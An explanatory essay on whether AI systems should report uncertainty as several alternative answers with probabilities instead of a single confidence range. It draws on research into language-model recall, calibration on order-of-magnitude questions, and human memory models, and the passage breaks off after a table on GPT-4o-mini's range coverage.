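# Should AI systems report multimodal uncertainty instead of single confidence ranges?

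## What is a multimodal report of uncertainty?

A multimodal report of uncertainty puts substantial probability on two or more separate answers to an unknown quantity and little on the answers in between. For example, someone might say of a bridge, "It opened in 1874, unless I'm thinking of a different bridge, in which case probably some time in the twentieth century." The term comes from statistics, where a mode is a peak in a distribution, and here it doesn't refer to AI models that handle images as well as text. Weather forecasters have dealt with multimodal forecasts since the 1980s. A language model's uncertainty can have the same shape when it answers from memory. The model may have a precise answer that also has a real chance of being wrong, and a single interval combines the precision and the chance of error into one width.

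### The basic terms

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to every possible answer. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of tomorrow's weather, which might be 80% sunny, 15% cloudy and 5% rainy. For a number, such as a temperature, the distribution is a curve with an area of 1 beneath it. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a predictive distribution over future quantities or events. The same idea applies to past facts that the forecaster doesn't know.

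Language models fit this description fairly well. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a model implicitly encodes a distribution over possible answers to a question. "Belief" is shorthand for that distribution and implies nothing about whether a model has a mental life. A model can hold a belief with two peaks but report only one of them.

A peak (or mode) is a value more probable than the values around it. Daily temperatures in July in one town usually have one peak. Car traffic over a working day has two, one in the morning and one in the evening. Unordered answers, such as the names of diseases, have no neighboring values, so a peak is any answer with a sizeable probability.

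A mixture is a distribution made by weighting two or more simpler ones. Each value drawn from a 60/40 mixture has a 60% chance of coming from the first component and a 40% chance of coming from the second. A mixture of two distributions can still have only one peak. For example, an equal mixture of two normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, has two peaks only if their centres are more than 2 apart. Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, used mixtures of this kind to check whether their statistical test could tell one peak from two.

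Now the running example. Someone asks a model what year an obscure bridge opened, and the model half remembers 1874. Its belief has weight 0.6 in a normal distribution at 1874 with a standard deviation of 1 year, and weight 0.4 in a normal distribution at 1930 with a standard deviation of 25 years. As a formula, the probability density at year *y* is

p(y) = 0.6 · N(y; 1874, 1²) + 0.4 · N(y; 1930, 25²)

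where N(y; μ, σ²) is the normal curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. The narrow part is the recall component, meaning the answer if memory is right. The wide part is the guess component: the spread of answers that the model would give from general knowledge of when such bridges went up, if it had no memory of this one. Plotted, the curve has a tall spike at 1874, falls almost to zero within a few years, and climbs again to a low, broad hump around 1930.

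The weight and the standard deviation measure different kinds of uncertainty. The weight of 0.6 is the chance that the memory is right, and the standard deviation of 1 year is how precise the memory is if it is right. For example, someone can be quite sure they read "1874" but quite unsure that the sentence was about this bridge.

A single range is one unbroken interval with a stated probability of containing the answer, such as "between 12 and 18 degrees, 90%". Coverage is the share of questions for which the stated range contains the answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured coverage on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). The 90% ranges from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, contained the right order of magnitude on 63% of the questions,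 so the model was overconfident.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecaster is right. If a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them should be correct. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as possible subject to calibration. A forecaster who gives the same broad distribution every day, based on long-run averages, can be perfectly calibrated in terms of coverage but still not very useful.

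A simulation shows why coverage alone is a weak test of a forecast's shape. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number from a standard normal distribution, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution centered on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the first number and gave the correct distribution for the outcome. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the same wide distribution. An "unfocused" forecaster gave an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, with the direction chosen by a coin toss.

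| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% ranges | Average width of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |

All three forecasters have good coverage, even though the unfocused one included a spurious component in every forecast. You therefore can't tell from good coverage alone whether the belief behind a range has one peak or two, or whether the peaks are in the right places.

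The last basic term is the overseer, the person or automated checker who decides whether to accept, check or reject a model's output. An editor who finds "1874" in a draft and must decide whether to print it or send someone to the county archive is an overseer. So is a program that forwards every low-confidence answer to a human. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives a medical example, in which low confidence in a diagnosis automatically triggers a closer look by a physician.

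### Where several peaks come from

The bridge belief has two peaks, one from recall and one from guessing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives some reason to think that language models are often in this position. It distinguishes facts that a model has encoded, meaning it can reproduce them when given the kind of passage in which they originally appeared, from facts that it can recall when simply asked. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The paper compares some of these failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state in people, since letting the model reason before it answers often brings the fact back. The study grades answers as right or wrong and doesn't measure the whole belief, so it is more direct evidence that recall can be unreliable than that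 a belief has any particular two-peaked curve.

Suppose instead that the training data contained both 1874 and 1891 for the bridge, one of them the year of a reconstruction. The model's belief then has two narrow peaks, and the wide hump may be small or absent. Missing evidence can also produce two peaks, even when no memory is wrong. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, for whom a clinician suspects either appendicitis or a right-sided kidney stone, with no sensible diagnosis in between.

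An ambiguous question can also have more than one correct answer. If the bridge opened to trains in 1874 and to cars in 1930, then "when did it open?" has two correct answers, and a model might know both. The probabilities of the alternatives can add up to at most 1 when only one answer can be right, but they can add up to more when several can be right together, because whether each one is right is then a separate yes-or-no question. The clinician in the example from Puri and colleagues faces both situations at once, since there is one true diagnosis, still unknown, and two tests (a blood count and a urine analysis) that are both correct to order.

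The future can also branch. An election goes to one candidate or the other, and the tax rate two years later may depend on who wins. Bertossa and colleagues show an example from weather, a temperature forecast for a point in the Southern Ocean with two clusters of outcomes. In the warmer cluster, the air is close to the freezing point of water, which suggests open sea. In the colder one, there may be ice, which would insulate the air from the warmer water below.

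That forecast came from an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same weather that start from slightly different estimates of present conditions or use slightly altered physics. *Medium Range Ensemble*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a current set of 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast. Users of ensembles met the problem of several peaks early because they could see the separate forecasts fall into groups. The Met Office system that began in November 1985 already applied a cluster analysis to its seven forecasts. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, believes that system was the first of its kind to run in real time.

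These sources can overlap. A model might have two possible dates for the bridge and also a fair chance that both are wrong, which makes three components. Distinguishing the sources still matters because each calls for a different response. Checking the archive settles a doubtful memory, asking the user settles an ambiguity, and when the future could go two ways, there may be nothing to do except prepare for both.

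### Five forms of report

The table shows the bridge belief in each of the five forms. The endpoints of the single range appear as letters because they depend on how one builds the range.

| Form of report | The bridge belief in that form |
|---|---|
| Single range | Between year A and year B, 90% |
| One answer with a confidence | Within three years of 1874, 60% |
| Recalled answer, its probability and a fallback range | Within three years of 1874, 60%; if that is wrong, two chances in three that it was between 1905 and 1955 |
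| List of alternatives with probabilities | About 1874, 60%; some other year, 40% |
| Full distribution | A probability for every year, or the formula for p(y) |

A single range cannot show a gap. One of the methods that Epstein and colleagues tried illustrates this. They took the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to different whole numbers and collected the most probable numbers until their total probability passed the required level. The resulting set can have gaps. To score it as a range, they replaced it with the full range from its lowest number to its highest, including the gaps. This was reasonable because they were grading ranges, but it discarded the information in the model's probabilities about the numbers in between.

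A single answer with a confidence keeps the sharp memory. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a typical two-step procedure. One prompt tells the model to give a short best guess with no sign of doubt, and another asks it for the probability that this answer is wrong. The overseer learns how much to trust 1874, but not where the true date might lie if 1874 is wrong. The confidence is also hard to interpret until someone specifies what counts as correct. In the bridge example, the 60% applies to any date within three years of 1874, and the exact year is far less likely to be right.

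Reporting a recalled answer with a fallback range supplies that missing part. This form closely fits a know-or-guess belief, because it reports each component separately, but it is a poor fit for two rival memories. A fallback range wide enough to include 1891 would hide that 1891 is a specific candidate.

A list is the natural way to report rival candidates. Puri and colleagues trained a model to give several answers. In one of their examples, a patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. Other researchers get lists by prompting alone. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for the two best guesses and the probability that each is correct. That prompt doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are consistent. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model's probabilities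 for two guesses to a single-answer question add up to 110%.

They propose a full distribution, in which the model lists all the answers it considers possible and gives each a probability. The list includes a "None of the above" entry for any answers the model could not list, and the probabilities must sum to exactly 1. This works well enough for diagnoses or multiple-choice questions, but it would be awkward for the bridge, because most of the guess component is spread over decades and no single year in it is worth listing. Nearly 40% of the probability would end up under "None of the above", with no indication that the years around 1930 are likelier than the years around 1800.

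A distribution over a number needs a different layout, such as a probability for each decade or the parameters of a mixture. The bridge belief takes five parameters: one weight (the other follows from it), two centres and two standard deviations. The report with a recalled answer and a fallback range contains about as many numbers, and a reader who assumes normal curves can convert either into the other. The full distribution therefore gives an overseer hardly any more information for a belief of this shape. The extra length is justified when the belief has some other shape, or when nobody knows in advance what shape to expect.

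## Do language models either know an answer or guess?

The bridge belief assumes that a model either remembers a fact or doesn't. The evidence supports a looser version. Language models often fail to produce facts they have stored, and they have some internal sign of whether a name is familiar. But the same model can recall a fact when asked one way and miss it when asked another, and the internal sign is only moderately reliable as a guide to whether the answer is right. A know-or-guess belief still fits reasonably well for facts a model has to recall, but much less well for quantities it has to work out.

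### The same fact can be known and not known

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The fact counted as encoded if the model could either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass a harder test, answering four questions without the article, two in the direction in which the article states the fact and two in reverse. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Paterson is the answer to the direct questions, and Love and Money is the answer to the reverse questions.

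Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers ran the four questions with and without thinking, which is text the model generates for itself before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't pass by working out the answer.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but missed even with thinking |
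|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

In Calderon and colleagues' summary, the frontier models of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse. The small open Gemma models mostly failed because they hadn't encoded many of the facts at all.

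This makes it hard to keep a fixed split between what a model knows and what it guesses. Suppose the model has read an article that gives 1874 as the bridge's opening date. It might produce 1874 every time when shown the start of that article, but only five times out of eight when asked for the date with no context. If asked which bridge in the county opened in 1874, it might name the wrong one. The model has stored one fact, but its chance of recalling that fact differs in each case. The 0.6 weight in the bridge belief therefore applies only to one question, asked in one context and with one amount of thinking. Simple rewording seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests that compared formal with conversational phrasings.

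Recall is least reliable for obscure facts, such as the opening dates of minor bridges. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, against 99.5% for the most visited fifth. It directly recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. Reversing the question also lowered GPT-5's direct recall of its encoded facts, from 83% to 74%. When the models could pick the answer from four options, reversed questions were no harder than the original ones, so the models could often recognize an answer that they couldn't produce.

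Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the thinking-trained models had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most about 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. With thinking, these models got more questions right at least once in eight answers, and also more right nearly every time. If thinking only made answers more varied, the first number would rise, because one of the eight would be more likely to be right by luck, but the second would fall. That happened with the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers simply prompted to reason step by step. In the bridge belief, thinking seems to move weight from the guess component to the recall component, at least in models trained for it.

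The study can't show how switch-like recall is for a single question, because a question answered correctly five times out of eight counts the same as one answered correctly all eight times. If most scores were near zero or eight, that would suggest a switch, while a spread of scores in between would mean that models often hold partial weights. Calderon and colleagues tried stricter cut-offs, up to 99%, and their main conclusions held, although the exact proportions changed. The scores also don't separate a rival memory (eight wrong answers that all give 1891) from a guess component (eight different wrong years), since both count as zero out of eight.

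### Some wrong answers contain the right one

*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to make the same point more strongly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, by training it further on multiple-choice medical questions, then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On facts they asked about in both formats, the share of open-ended answers that matched the correct answer fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. In the model's ranking of possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) for its answer, the correct one stayed near the top and came first about as often as before.

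Medical training hadn't erased the trivia, and it may not have made the trivia hard to recall either. Chen and colleagues inspected 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had answered wrongly. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer. The medical training examples contained an option followed by an explanation, and the fine-tuned model had learned to add explanations. A typical failure began with the right word but continued into a sentence, so it didn't match the short reference answer. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

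This weakens the study as evidence about memory. If the 300 cases are typical, fewer than a quarter of the new failures involved anything other than format, and those include refusals and some correct answers that the strict matching rejected. The study is better evidence of a measurement problem. Someone who estimates the weight of a recall component by asking the question many times and counting exact matches will underestimate it whenever the model puts 1874 inside a paragraph. Calderon and colleagues' grading is less prone to this error because they used another language model as the grader, and it accepted differences in wording.

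### How a model marks an unfamiliar name

Whether a model needs to report a two-part distribution depends on how well it can tell correct recall from false recall. If a model could always tell them apart, a single range would be enough, because it could report a narrow range when it recalled the answer and a wide one when it didn't.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal inside two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of many separate features, with only a few active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

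Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked across all four entity types. One feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the made-up "Turquoise Submarine". Even the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown feature. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers of the network.

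When the researchers then strengthened the unknown feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known feature on a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model stopped refusing and invented an answer. They traced part of the mechanism to how these models process names. Early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later components called attention heads copy facts about the entity from there to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the unknown feature made those heads attend less to the name, so less information about the entity could reach the answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

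This is the most direct evidence that a language model has something like a switch between knowing and guessing, but it has two limitations. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities that fell between known and unknown, which are the ones a half-remembered bridge resembles. Their tool also sets each feature to zero below a cut-off and lets it vary freely above, so it could make a graded signal look more like a switch.

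Recognizing a name is also different from knowing a particular fact. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about the bridge without learning when it opened. In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. They found the best one in an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, this feature is stronger on the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

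A made-up example shows what a signal of that quality does to the bridge belief. Suppose that 60% of the dates that a model recalls for obscure bridges are right. An internal doubt signal stays quiet for 80% of the right dates and for 30% of the wrong ones, which would score 75 on the same scale. When the signal is quiet, the chance that the date is right is

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80

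and when the signal is active, the chance is

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30.

The signal is useful because it moves the weight from 60% up to 80% or down to 30%, but either way the belief still has two sizeable parts. Only a nearly perfect signal would turn every belief into a plain memory or a plain guess. Larger and newer models may have better signals, in which case fewer of their know-or-guess beliefs would have two sizeable parts.

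### Psychologists have had the same argument about people

Researchers on human memory have argued for years about whether people either remember something or guess. In *Discrete fixed-resolution representations in visual working memory*, Zhang and Luck (2008) showed people three or six colored squares for 0.1 seconds. After the screen went blank for 0.9 seconds, it marked one of the squares, and people clicked on a color wheel to report its color. Many clicks landed close to the right color, and the rest were spread around the wheel.

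Zhang and Luck fitted a mixture to these errors. *mixtur*, a software package for experiments of this type, uses this formula for it:

p(θ̂) = (1 − p_u) · φ_κ(θ̂ − θ) + p_u · 1/(2π)

Here θ is the true color as an angle on the wheel, θ̂ is the reported color, and φ_κ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle. The probability of guessing is p_u, and a guess can land anywhere on the wheel. The formula has the same form as the one for the bridge belief, except that a flat guess component replaces the broad hump around 1930.

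The probability that the marked color was in memory was 0.84 with three squares and 0.41 with six, which works out to about 2.5 remembered colors in both cases. The precision of the remembered colors hardly changed, with standard deviations of 21 and 23 degrees. In another experiment, the researchers covered the squares with a distracting pattern after either 110 or 340 milliseconds. The earlier pattern made people much less likely to remember a color but didn't make the remembered colors less precise, as you would expect if a memory either forms or doesn't.

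Harlow and Donaldson (2013), in *Source accuracy data reveal the thresholded nature of human episodic memory*, reached a similar conclusion about longer-lasting memories. People studied words, each paired with a point on a circle, and later tried to mark each word's point. Recall sometimes failed completely, and it failed more often after longer delays, so the failures can't all have come from never learning the point. A thesis that used the same kind of task, *Characterising and measuring human episodic memory*, adds that successful recall varies in strength, so memories above the threshold can still be sharp or vague. *The neural mechanism underlying recollection is sensitive to the quality of episodic memory* reports matching brain recordings, in which a known electrical marker of recall varied with the precision of the answer when recall succeeded and was absent when it failed.

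The rival view is that memories only ever get weaker, and that what looks like guessing comes from very weak memories. Brady, Robinson and Williams, in *Noisy and hierarchical visual memory across timescales*, describe newer work in which memories vary continuously in strength or precision. One model of this kind uses a single number for the strength of a memory. Seeing a red square makes red feel familiar, pink somewhat familiar, and green and blue hardly familiar. Random noise then disturbs the familiarity of every color on the wheel, and the person reports whichever color feels most familiar. If the memory is strong, the person nearly always reports red or a color close to it. If it is weak, noise often makes an unrelated color feel most familiar, and because there are so many unrelated colors, these errors spread almost evenly around the wheel. The model has no guessing state, yet it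 fits the color-wheel errors as well as the mixture model does, with fewer adjustable numbers.

Fitting a mixture of remembering and guessing can also mislead. According to *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection*, Van den Berg and colleagues fitted this mixture to the output of a model in which people never guess and precision varies from one memory to the next. The estimated guess rate still rose with the number of items, as it does in real data. According to *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability*, a weaker neural signal behind a memory can raise the estimated guess rate and leave estimated precision unchanged, even though precision has fallen. That paper doesn't deny that people sometimes guess, as they must if they blink while the squares are on the screen.

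The critics seem to be right that a good fit to a mixture doesn't prove there are two states. But the threshold side has the stronger case that recall can fail completely, because the effect of delay and the brain recordings don't depend only on the shape of the errors. These findings don't transfer directly to language models, which don't store facts the way people store the colors of squares, but the warning about method still applies. A researcher could fit a recall component and a guess component to a model's sampled answers and get plausible weights for both, even if the model has no such components.

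### Telling a mixture from one peak with heavy tails

The two accounts are hard to tell apart on a color wheel, partly because guesses are spread evenly around it. They only raise the baseline under a single peak, and heavy tails (a higher than usual chance of answers far from the center) have much the same effect. The mixture that Zhang and Luck fitted has only one peak, so even if their account were entirely correct, it wouldn't show that beliefs about colors are multimodal.

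Dates are easier because general knowledge provides its own central estimate. The bridge belief can be compared with a Cauchy curve, which has a single peak and very heavy tails. This curve is centered on 1874 and scaled to put 60% of its probability within three years of that date, as the bridge belief does.

| Opening date | Bridge belief | One peak with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1871 | Under 1% | 20% |
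| 1871 to 1877 | 60% | 60% |
| 1877 to 1905 | 6% | 18% |
| After 1905 | 34% | 2% |

Both curves give 1874 the same probability, but they differ in where they place the bridge's date if 1874 is wrong. A weak memory of 1874 should produce errors on both sides of that year, most of them fairly close to it. A failed memory should produce errors around 1930, whatever date the model had stored. To see the difference, a researcher needs questions whose true answers are far from what general knowledge suggests. For a bridge that opened in 1928, the two components would overlap and form one peak with heavy tails, even if the model did either remember or guess.

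A model's second answer, given after it is told that its first was wrong, is also informative. If the model has a single blurred memory, the second answer should be only a few years away, such as 1872 or 1877. If it is not using its memory, the answer should jump to the twentieth century, and if it has two rival memories, the answer should be 1891. *Probabilistic and rich individual working memories revealed by a betting game* gives a reason to look beyond people's first answers too. Players could place several bets on what they had seen. Their first bets resembled the single answers in earlier studies, with an apparent guess rate of 37% for five items. The paper concludes that estimates of memory capacity may depend more on the responses people give than on what their memories contain. Similarly, a model's most likely answer may be a poor summary of its belief.

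Researchers can also test this by making recall harder. Zhang and Luck (2009) proposed that if human memories fade gradually, their precision should fall with time, whereas if they disappear suddenly, the chance that a memory remains should fall instead. The equivalent for a language model would be to compare its answers about popular and obscure facts, or its answers with and without thinking. A change only in the share of answers near the stored date would favor a mixture of knowing and guessing, while a wider spread of answers around that date would favor one graded memory.

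One weakness of this test is that the measured precision depends on the shape the researcher assumes for the recall component. *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory* makes this point about the color-wheel results. If the true component isn't a normal curve, its tails can be counted as part of the guess component. The position of the errors is harder to explain this way, so the best single piece of evidence would be a cluster of wrong answers around the value that general knowledge suggests, with few answers between that cluster and the correct value.

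### Looking up a date and estimating a quantity

All of this concerns questions whose answers someone has written down. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a model couldn't guess, such as the name of a band's bassist, which it either retrieves or doesn't. They allowed for facts that a model hadn't encoded but could get right with thinking, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Such facts made up at most 3.2% of the total for any model. The share would presumably be much larger on questions chosen to be guessable.

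Now suppose someone asks how many liters of paint it would take to repaint the bridge. Probably no document gives the answer, so the model has to multiply the bridge's length by its surface area per meter and by the paint needed per square meter. Suppose the model is unsure of each quantity by about a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, so if the three errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result is 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52. That corresponds to a factor of a little over three. If each of the three uncertainties has a single bell-shaped peak on the logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the answer does too. A single range describes this belief well, and no part of the belief comes from a recalled answer that might be wrong.

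A model can still use a half-remembered number in an estimate. Suppose it has two candidate lengths for the bridge, one five times the other, and is otherwise certain of the length. Their base-10 logarithms differ by 0.7. The other two quantities together contribute a standard deviation of about 0.42, and the estimate's distribution can have two peaks only if the logarithms differ by more than twice that, or about 0.85. The distribution therefore has a single peak, whatever the weights of the two lengths. If the model is instead unsure whether the length it remembers was in meters or kilometers, the candidates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the distribution has two peaks.

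Many numerical questions involve both lookup and estimation. The bridge's opening year is a fact to look up, but the fallback answer, the hump around 1930, is an estimate. The age of the bridge's oldest surviving photograph might be on record or might need working out, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Whether a single range is adequate depends on how much of the answer relies on one uncertain memory and how far the answer would move if that memory were wrong.

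## What do AI systems report now, and how accurate are their ranges?

Developers ask language models to be honest about uncertainty but mostly don't specify how to report it. When researchers asked models from 2023 to 2025 for a single range at a stated confidence level, the ranges were much too narrow, and asking for a higher confidence level hardly widened them. This pattern would appear if models put a narrow range around a half-remembered answer, but at least two other causes would also produce it.

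### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI organized the October 29, 2026 version around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and the October update retired most of the detailed style guidance. The October notes list new guidance on memory, personalization and oversight, among other topics, but none on ranges or alternative answers.

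*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide. Earlier versions included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which a model can set aside if the context implies it should. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

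This ranking assumes that a model gives a single answer, right or wrong, with some degree of hedging. Suppose a model gives the bridge's opening date as 1874 or, failing that, probably between 1905 and 1955, and the true date is 1930. The ranking would arguably treat this as a hedged wrong answer and place it below no answer, even though the fallback range included the true date.

In the January 2026 version of the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asked Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Calibration is a reasonable standard for reports with one peak or several, so this request doesn't settle which form to use. Neither the request nor the honesty value in OpenAI's Spec includes an instruction to give a second answer or a second range.

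### Asking for 99% instead of 90%

The most direct test of single ranges is FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions that Epstein and colleagues released in October 2025. They took the questions from Science Olympiad, a school science competition, and used 500 to adjust their methods and 500 for testing. Each correct answer is a whole power of ten. They prompted models to give the lowest and highest powers of ten in a range with a set confidence of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%, or a single power of ten if that value alone held enough of the probability.

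The main models were small, cheap ones: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. Their 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%.

Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested confidence rose, which is stranger than the overconfidence itself. A slightly overconfident model should still give wider ranges when asked for 99% confidence instead of 90%, and its coverage should rise. Here the ranges missed more than one time in three at both levels, even though the permitted miss rate fell from one in ten to one in a hundred.

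Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage from outside the model, using a method called conformal prediction. They measured how far the true answers fell outside the model's ranges on the first 500 questions and calculated the smallest widening that would have reached the target coverage on that set. They then widened every range on the test questions by that same number of powers of ten. This brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. But the range widens by the same amount whether the model answered exactly right or could only guess, so the corrected ranges are not much better at separating the two cases.

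### Two explanations with the same formula

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with what they call a perception tunnel. Suppose the model has a reasonable belief about the answer, but each time someone asks, it sees only a slice of that belief. The slice holds a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random from one query to the next. The model takes the slice for the whole and reports a range that covers the requested share of it, which is 1 − α (0.9 for a 90% range). If the full belief is calibrated, then

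coverage = β · (1 − α)

With β = 0.65, asking for 90% confidence gives 58.5% coverage, and asking for 99% gives about 64%. Coverage can't rise above 65% at any requested confidence level.

Now suppose instead that the model has a know-or-guess belief and reports a range for the recall component alone. In the bridge example, a 90% range for that component runs from about 1872.4 to 1875.6, and a 99% range runs from about 1871.4 to 1876.6. The memory is right with probability 0.6, and the guess component puts almost nothing in either range. Writing *w* for the weight of the recall component,

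coverage ≈ *w* · (1 − α)

which is the same formula with a different letter. Coverage is about 54% for the 90% range and 60% for the 99% range.

Coverage should vary even less with the requested confidence level on FermiEval, because the answers are whole powers of ten. If the model recalls the right power, even the narrowest range around it contains the answer. If the model does this on 60% of the questions, and its range contains the answer by luck on 5% of the others, coverage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62% at every confidence level.

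| Confidence requested | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Tunnel showing 65% of the belief | Narrow range around a value that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 62% |

With 500 questions, each measured figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either explanation. I chose the 65% and the 60% to fit the data, and anyone testing either explanation on these figures would do the same, because neither explanation gives the number in advance.

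Coverage measures only how often a range contains the answer, but the two accounts differ on where the answer falls when it is outside the range.

FermiEval scores a range by adding its width to a penalty for missing the true answer. At the 99% level, the penalty is 200 points for each power of ten between the range and the answer. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 238 points. If the widths account for only a few of those points, its misses averaged around three powers of ten, a factor of about a thousand. Misses that large look more like the result of a wrong initial estimate than of cutting off slightly too much of the tail. But some answers in the set are as extreme as 10^100, so a few enormous misses could produce the same average.

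The know-or-guess account is less plausible here because a model has to estimate most of these answers instead of recalling them. But a model can still make one bad assumption early and build a narrow range on it, which has the same effect as a false memory. In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which a model becomes more confident by conditioning on its own written reasoning.

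Asking each question many times would be a better test. In the tunnel account, the ranges should vary within one belief, and Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling them could then recover the full range. For a 90% range, you would take the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. In the simplest know-or-guess account, the model would recall the same value each time, so pooling would add almost nothing. If recall varies, as Calderon and colleagues found, the ranges should jump between separate values.

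### Models may also ignore the number

A simpler explanation for flat coverage is that the confidence level in the prompt has no effect on the model's ranges. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of this. Overprecision is psychologists' term for being too sure that one's answer is accurate. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers, from finance, medicine and a general test called MMLU. They asked for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, and the prompt explained what the lower and upper bounds meant.

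They also asked each question several times and combined the ranges. Averaging takes the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds. Merging takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the correct answer when it replied without step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | 60% requested | 95% requested | Three ranges averaged | Three ranges merged |
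|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 21% | 19% | 34% |
| Medicine | 60% | 60% | 57% | 71% |
| MMLU | 69% | 67% | 65% | 76% |

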